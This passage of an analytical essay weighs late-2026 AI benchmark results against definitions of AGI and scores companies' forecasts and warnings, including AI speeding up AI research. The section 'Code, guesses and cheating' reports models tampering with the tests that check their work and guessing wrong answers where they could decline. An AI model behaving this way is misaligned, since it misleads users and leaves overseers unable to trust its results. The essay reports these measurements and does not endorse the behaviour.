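Epoch also runs FrontierMath, whose hardest level, Tier 4, has problems that could take a specialist weeks. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check, and the model works without help. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports, and Epoch declared the level saturated. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has access to many of the problems, which is a reason to give more weight to the Lean proofs, because they solve problems that had no known answer that could have leaked.

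The companies publish these results partly for publicity. Hindustan Times calls them an unusual form of marketing and reports that OpenAI used millions of dollars' worth of computing on the most famous problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved one. The commercial motive affects which results the public hears about, but it matters much less here than it does for a warning, because anyone can check the proofs in Lean.

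### Medical diagnosis

In a diagnosis study Microsoft published in Science on October 22, 2026, its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist doctors worked through the same simulated cases. They started each case with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests until they were ready to name the disease. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the doctors 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

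Nobody helped the system during a case, although Microsoft's engineers had designed the procedure it follows. The doctors could look things up, which answers the main objection to the study's earlier version, from 2025, in which doctors had to work from memory and got about 20% right.

Microsoft built MAI-DxO, ran the study and funded it, and the comparison favors the system in two ways. In a real hospital, a generalist would refer most patients like these to a specialist. The simulated patients also give clear answers and never have vague symptoms that turn out to be harmless. Still, MAI-DxO has a large lead on the emergency cases, which are closer to what doctors see every day. The study is good evidence that AI can make a diagnosis from information someone has gathered, but it didn't test whether real patients would recover sooner.

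### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that relies on donations, created the test. The model plays simple turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out what its moves do and how to win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games at the first attempt, while every leading model scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026.

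ARC Prize's scoring penalizes extra actions heavily. For each level, it divides the number of actions needed by the second-best of ten first-time human players by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where that player took 10 gets 1% for the level. A model that took about a quarter more actions than the player on every level would score 63%.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in a second set-up that also preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

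*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits Astra's second, higher score to the software around the model. That seems too dismissive of the score. Using a harness can be cheating if its designers build in knowledge of the game. With one harness described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and zero on a game they didn't. But Astra's harness contained nothing about the games and only let the model remember its own thinking, as a human player does. The higher score is a fairer comparison with people, though the standard score is better for comparing models with each other.

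Several models have caught up since. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%, and DeepSeek's best open model scored 5.81%, slightly less than OpenAI scored in July. So a model a few months behind can fail nearly every game while the leading models solve nearly all of them.

Even so, the games are small closed worlds with a definite way to win, and ASCII.jp reports that ARC Prize itself doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of AGI.

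### Tasks that take a person a week

METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It pays skilled programmers, with about five years' experience on average, to do a large set of tasks and records how long they take. Then it gives the same tasks to a model. The model's "time horizon" is the task length, measured in the programmers' time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. Donations fund this work. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest score.

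A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. People often misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that a model can do every two-hour task half the time, or that it can work alone for two hours.

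By May 2026 the best model could finish tasks that take a person 16 hours, and METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's next update, came out on November 20 and used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

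Marcus objected in May, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He is right that the threshold matters, since Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of about 16 hours at 50% but only about 4 hours at 80%. METR answers that both horizons have grown along very similar trends, so a stricter standard delays each milestone without changing the direction of progress.

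A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Each comes with clear instructions, and a computer can mark most of the answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how agents did on whatever work the company's own researchers gave them. It estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves models to customers.

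In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to calculate how long a task agents can do with 80% reliability, and gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. METR-style estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the difference arises because METR times programmers who are new to the project, while an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. If that explains a factor of ten, real work is still three or four times harder for agents than METR's tasks. At METR's doubling rate, models would close a fourfold gap in about seven months if they improved as fast at messy work as at tidy work, but Naam thinks they don't.

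### Code, guesses and cheating

In October 2026 Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, launched FrontierCode 2.0. The test grades changes to existing software on whether the people who maintain it would accept them, so clumsy code can fail even if it runs correctly, which is what ordinary coding tests check. Claude Fable 5.2 got the best score in Anthropic's November comparison, 49.1%. A model that can finish a week's work on METR's tasks therefore still fails about half the time when its code has to be good enough for maintainers to accept.

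Models also vary a lot in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that sells its data to businesses, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It calculates the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

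Suppose a lawyer asks 1,000 questions and the model can't answer 400 of them correctly. The lawyer would get 236 false answers mixed in with the true ones at Astra's rate, and 16 at Argon's. Google's figures show that developers can greatly reduce guessing, so this weakness is probably not inherent to language models. But Astra, one of the most capable models in the world, has the highest rate of the four, so greater capability alone doesn't eliminate guessing.

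An agent can also cheat, for example by tampering with the test that checks its work. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a start-up that sells AI security services, began publishing how often models cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper Google model, in 62.8%.

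Astra did worst of the four on guessing and best on avoiding cheating, so a model can be reliable in one way and unreliable in another. Cheating also makes other scores harder to trust. METR has people review suspicious runs before it publishes a time horizon, and a test without such a review may be measuring how well a model cheats.

### Judging what is worth doing

Models do worst on tasks whose answers a computer cannot check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two did about as well as random guessing, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, did worse.

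The sample is only 92 pairs, and someone tossing a coin would get 60% or better about 4% of the time, so even the best model may have had no skill at this. The experts' verdicts also explain some of the difficulty, since people matched them only about three-quarters of the time. But models showed no gains on this test in the same months that they made huge gains in mathematics.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's November update, in which METR asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

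The likely reason is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so it works well when a computer can check them immediately, but nobody can immediately tell whether a research proposal was a good idea. Training on tasks with checkable answers might still improve models' work on tasks without them, and MIT Technology Review, whose article Newsroom America relied on, treats whether it will as the central question. Judgement may take longer to improve than mathematics did, but on TASTE, at least, it has not begun to improve.

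### Physical tasks

Robots are improving faster than LeCun's remarks about 17-year-old drivers would suggest. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo, a public test in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot using only camera images. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's account that the model beat the other frontier models and most systems built specifically for robots. Anthropic also showed the model using real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, though companies choose which videos to release.

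Fable 5.2 is a general model, and Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for some of these tasks. Its performance on them suggests that a system trained mostly on text can learn something useful about the physical world.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This is impressive for a live line, but if the robot handled 1,000 parts in a shift, someone would still have to find and fix 40 mistakes. Sorting parts is also much easier than nursing or plumbing, where every room is different.

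### Learning on the job

A language model's weights stay fixed after its developer releases it, so it doesn't get better over months of use at a company, as a new employee often does. That is why GPT-5 got zero for storing new memories in Hendrycks's test. The tasks in that part of the test include recalling a story after a delay and applying a user's correction in later conversations without a reminder.

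Companies work around this by giving models notes to read or access to past conversations. Reynolds says these methods "fake persistence". That is a little unfair, because an assistant who looks up a client's preferences in a file serves the client just as well as one who remembers them. Notes help less with skills that people learn through practice and can't put into words, such as sensing that a colleague's estimate is too optimistic.

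Models have become good at learning within a single session, as the ARC games show, but it is an open question whether they retain what they learn. METR's results suggest how much retention matters, because METR compares models with people who are new to a project and notes that an experienced employee would do the same tasks faster. A model that starts every project with no experience of it has to be very capable to replace someone who has worked there for years.

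None of the tests described here measures how a model performs over months in the same job. An employer could run such a test fairly cheaply by giving a model and a new recruit the same work for six months, then comparing how much each had improved.

### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which few tests measure directly. In 2025 OpenAI made its own test of such work, GDPval. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their jobs, such as drafting a legal brief. Other professionals then compared the model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals on about 71% of the tasks.

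That is further from the charter's standard than it sounds, because each task came with everything needed to do it and the model had only to hand in one piece of work. Most jobs also involve finding out what the client wants and changing course when the client disagrees. OpenAI advertised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score but gave no GDPval result at launch, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

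The Remote Labor Index is a harder test of the same thing. The Center for AI Safety made it with Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers and is partly owned by Meta. They collected 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architectural drawings, animations and small video games, and judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI's version. When the index was published in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%.

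Those agents are now more than a year old, and today's would surely do better. But the gap between 2.5% and GDPval's 71%, in tests published within months of each other, shows how much results depend on whether someone has already divided the work into well-defined tasks. Forecasters could plausibly support very different predictions by citing only one of these figures.

### Which definitions of AGI the results meet

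Several organisations have used definitions that current models meet or nearly meet, and others have used definitions that these results barely bear on.

| Definition | What it requires | Do current models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester's first stage | Useful work in a particular field, under close supervision | Yes |
| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person does | Nearly, for short games; untested for most skills |
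| Google DeepMind's "competent AGI" | Matching the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks | Nearly |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Surpassing Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and working alone for up to weeks | In part |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | No, when last scored |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
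| OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 agreement | About $100 billion in profits | Not touched by these results |

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) declares that Astra is AGI, by a definition the firm had published 13 months earlier. Publishing the definition first was fair, but the standard it sets is low. A system can meet it by working in one field under supervision, and most people would call such a system a good tool rather than AGI. Forrester also stands to gain from the announcement because it sells companies advice on how to plan for AI.

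DeepMind's definition better fits how people use the term AGI. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that DeepMind's researchers compare AI with people who are skilled at each task, since employers hire specialists. By their 2025 update, AI had reached only the lowest level, "emerging". Since then, models have passed the median specialist in mathematics and probably in diagnosis. They still fall short because the definition also covers tasks such as planning and judging one's own work. A model that guesses at 59% of the questions it can't answer is not good at judging its own knowledge, but Gemini 4 Argon guesses at only 4%, which suggests that this gap could close soon.

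The evidence for the different parts of Amodei's definition is uneven. Models now outdo prize-winning mathematicians at solving problems that someone has already stated. About half the time, they can finish a software task that amounts to a week's work. METR's and TASTE's results suggest that they lack the judgement to run a research programme, which a "country of geniuses" would need a lot of.

The standard in OpenAI's charter, that AI outperform people at most economically valuable work, is the hardest to check. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, accepts that Astra may mark the start of an AGI era but finds no public evidence that it meets this standard. The profit test is much easier to check, and it has not been met because OpenAI still loses money.

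How close current models are to AGI, in the plain meaning of the term, depends on what counts as one kind of mental work. They are very close if each academic subject counts as one kind, but further off if each job does, because almost every job involves some judgement and gets easier with experience. Rerunning Hendrycks's ten sets of tasks on Fable 5.2 and Astra would narrow the disagreement over how close they are, and it would not require Anthropic's or OpenAI's agreement because the tasks are public.

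## Whether the companies' claims and forecasts have held up

It is too early to tell whether AGI will arrive when the companies expect it, but the dates for some of their leaders' shorter-term predictions have already passed. If commercial interest inflates these predictions, they should overestimate progress more than forecasts by people with nothing to sell. So far, the leaders have been somewhat too optimistic, while most independent forecasters have been too pessimistic, often by a wide margin.

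### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from several groups against what AI had achieved by October. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who took the leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

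| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks AI can do with 80% success by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
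| AI solves a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most people's, and he had not expected a score of 97% until 2030. The revenue result does not depend on the companies' own methods of annualizing sales. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion from July to September, a rate of $108 billion a year.

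The mathematics forecast in Katja Grace's survey was wrong by almost thirty years. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who expected AI to solve such problems soon. Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt has a financial interest in AI, having invested in companies including Anthropic, but his forecast was right.

Todd has leanings of his own. He founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of AI, and in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of falling for chief executives' hype, so his scoring vindicates him as well as the executives. But he also reports his own mistakes. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-level problem by the end of 2027, and his forecast of $225 billion in frontier AI revenue by the end of 2026 now looks too high.

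His comparison is also uneven. The superforecasters had to answer fixed questions with numbers, whereas company leaders chose what to predict and could stay vague. The leaders also expected fast progress, and their forecasts might have looked wrong if progress had slowed during these eighteen months instead of speeding up.

Company leaders should be the best forecasters, because they see new models months before anyone else. If they still overestimate progress, something is probably inflating their forecasts, though it need not be money. People with no AI product to sell wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and they also overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and in July they raised this estimate to about 75%. They underestimated revenue, predicting that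 the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### What forecasters and Anthropic's staff expect next

Independent forecasters still give much later dates than the companies for AI that can do nearly everything. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a poll from April and May 2026 about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

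Shorter-range forecasts by experts, superforecasters and the public have been too low. All three groups expected AI to be able to do tasks of 3 to 4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview could already do so in April. Experts expected eight-hour tasks in 2030 and superforecasters in 2028. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's models had reached almost nine hours by October, although this is extrapolated from a general index, not measured directly.

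The 2047 forecast could still be right despite these misses, because outperforming every kind of professional takes judgement and experience, which software tests barely measure. But the forecasters have little basis for confidence in such distant dates, and many have changed their minds recently. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* found that Todd was the only forecaster it tracked who moved his date for AGI earlier during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

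An older independent forecast moved much further. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published an influential estimate that put AGI in the 2050s, based on comparing the computing power available for AI with the amount a human brain might use. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that date no longer seems plausible, and Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022. Strictly, nobody can score her forecast until AGI arrives.

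Anthropic's staff expect much faster progress in AI than the public does. The company polled both groups in August and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap* (2026). Among staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve.

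Many of these employees own shares in Anthropic, but they can also try its unreleased models. Only 58% of them expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, a figure that thezvi thinks should have been above 95%. Nobody has defined "Nobel-level", and since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, it is unclear whether even the Riemann proof counts.

### Predictions with dates

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher than Todd. By September it had settled five well-known predictions and counted four as misses. Three of the misses came from company leaders Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

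The two verdicts differ partly because the site aims to grade the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. The site also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, while Todd treats that as a small error.

The table quotes some of the companies' main predictions. Several include "may" or "could", so the companies could deny that they were ever wrong. The verdicts still treat these statements as predictions, because most listeners would understand them that way.

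| Who and when | Wording | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence is possible "in a few thousand days" | Too vague |
| Altman, January 2025 | OpenAI is "confident we know how to build AGI" | Too vague |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | Wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | Wrong |
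| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | Wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners" in many fields, in two to four years | Not yet due |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Not yet due |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" in one to five years (Axios' paraphrase) | Not yet due |
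| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 "will likely see" systems that can "figure out novel insights" | Right |
| Amodei, September 2026 | In 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" | Not yet due |

Amodei made the prediction about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, which published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He didn't specify whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. It was wrong for the whole software industry, and even at Google DeepMind, AI was writing only a little over 75% of production code a year after his deadline.

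The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much of a programmer's job it does. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that people at DeepMind still had to work on about 88% of code changes. Amodei had said in the same answer that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do and whether its design was secure, and that AI would make them more productive until it could do those things too.

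Altman's prediction about agents was partly right. Programmers started using them widely in 2025, but few companies' output changed much that year. His prediction about novel insights has held up well, since AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

In these examples, the leaders have been better at predicting what models could do than how soon companies would change because of it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption. It is also a reason for caution about Amodei's forecast on office jobs, which depends on employers as well as models. Todd finds no large effect on employment so far, but the forecast runs until May 2030.

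Anthropic's prediction about powerful AI has the earliest deadline. Public models meet only part of Amodei's definition, and for the prediction to hold, they would need to acquire within a few months the judgement to run a research programme. Anthropic has stronger models that it hasn't released, so it may know something outsiders don't.

### GPT-2 and Mythos

Claims of danger are harder to check because precautions can prevent the harm. GPT-2 is an exception because OpenAI eventually dropped its precautions. In February 2019 it released only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released larger versions in May and August. By November, when it released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, two graduate students had already released their own copy. Large-scale GPT-2 propaganda did not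 follow.

OpenAI's warning was wrong about GPT-2. In OpenAI's defence, it had presented the staged release as an experiment in how to publish such models, and people did misuse later models in some of the ways it feared. OpenAI had no product to advertise at the time, but it needed money, and it created a profit-making arm the following month.

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted in April because of what it called a leap in hacking ability, has held up better. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. That ability arrived about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch was less sure that Mythos made much practical difference to finding flaws.

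Anthropic was therefore right about exploits, the more alarming half of its claim. Outsiders confirmed this two months later, which suggests that the company did not invent the danger to attract attention. Nobody can say how many attacks the restriction prevented, because nobody knows what criminals would have done with the model in April.

### A discovery that may not have been new

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which scientists use to edit genes. At the time, nobody knew what the system did. This claim is harder to verify than the company's mathematical proofs.

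CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

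The objection supports the claim that the enzyme system exists, because another team had found it too. But it casts doubt on whether Claude was first and how independently it worked, the two things that made the announcement impressive. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but no comparable tool can show how much help the agents had. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing the instructions its staff gave the agents.

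### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He said this was starting to happen across the industry. If he is right, AI will advance faster than forecasts based on the old pace predict.

A month later Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own research. It surveyed 12 senior leaders and specialists and tracked its models on an index made from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

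These figures contradict Amodei less than they seem to. They amount to a 30% increase in pace, which is hard to distinguish from chance with only about six months of data. DeepMind failed to establish a speed-up, but it didn't rule one out.

Google's leaders also described the situation differently. In the same week as the report, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on the path of recursive self-improvement. Later in October, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice president at DeepMind and Google's chief AI architect, said researchers and models were working "hand in hand to advance capabilities faster", according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

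Newer models may explain part of Kavukcuoglu's change of emphasis, but not Brin's remark. The difference in audience is a more likely explanation. Brin and Kavukcuoglu were promoting new models. The report was a safety assessment, and a finding of a large speed-up would have given Google a reason to take stronger precautions.

Anthropic's statements show a similar difference. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe,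 but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement was more cautious than its private one, which is the opposite of hype. But caution was in the company's interest here, because its safety policy attaches consequences to crossing the threshold. A company can have reasons to exaggerate its progress to investors and play it down in a safety report.

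The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work at the company. METR found that Anthropic's scores on a general index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

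METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, but is very unsure of the figure. It is confident that Anthropic's speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other resources. These findings can both be partly right, because AI companies also spend money on things other than training.

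Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. Those who used its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. If 45% of a research project's time is spent on things AI can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish, doing the rest 12 times as fast would make the whole project about twice as fast. But the employees may also be overestimating the effect. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, objected to its small sample and wording, and noted that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

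Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani report that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about one of the companies' most important claims.

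METR's estimate still supports Amodei's statement as far as Anthropic is concerned, though "drastically" is a strong word for a speed-up that could be as low as 1.3 times. The estimate also surprised independent researchers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

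It is much less certain that the acceleration will continue. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation. Two independent researchers, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, debated the question in November. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

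Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who spoke to the consultancy Gladstone AI expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months, or by October 2027 at the latest. According to OpenAI's own figures, its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. That is rapid progress, but the agents still failed at about two-thirds of these tasks.
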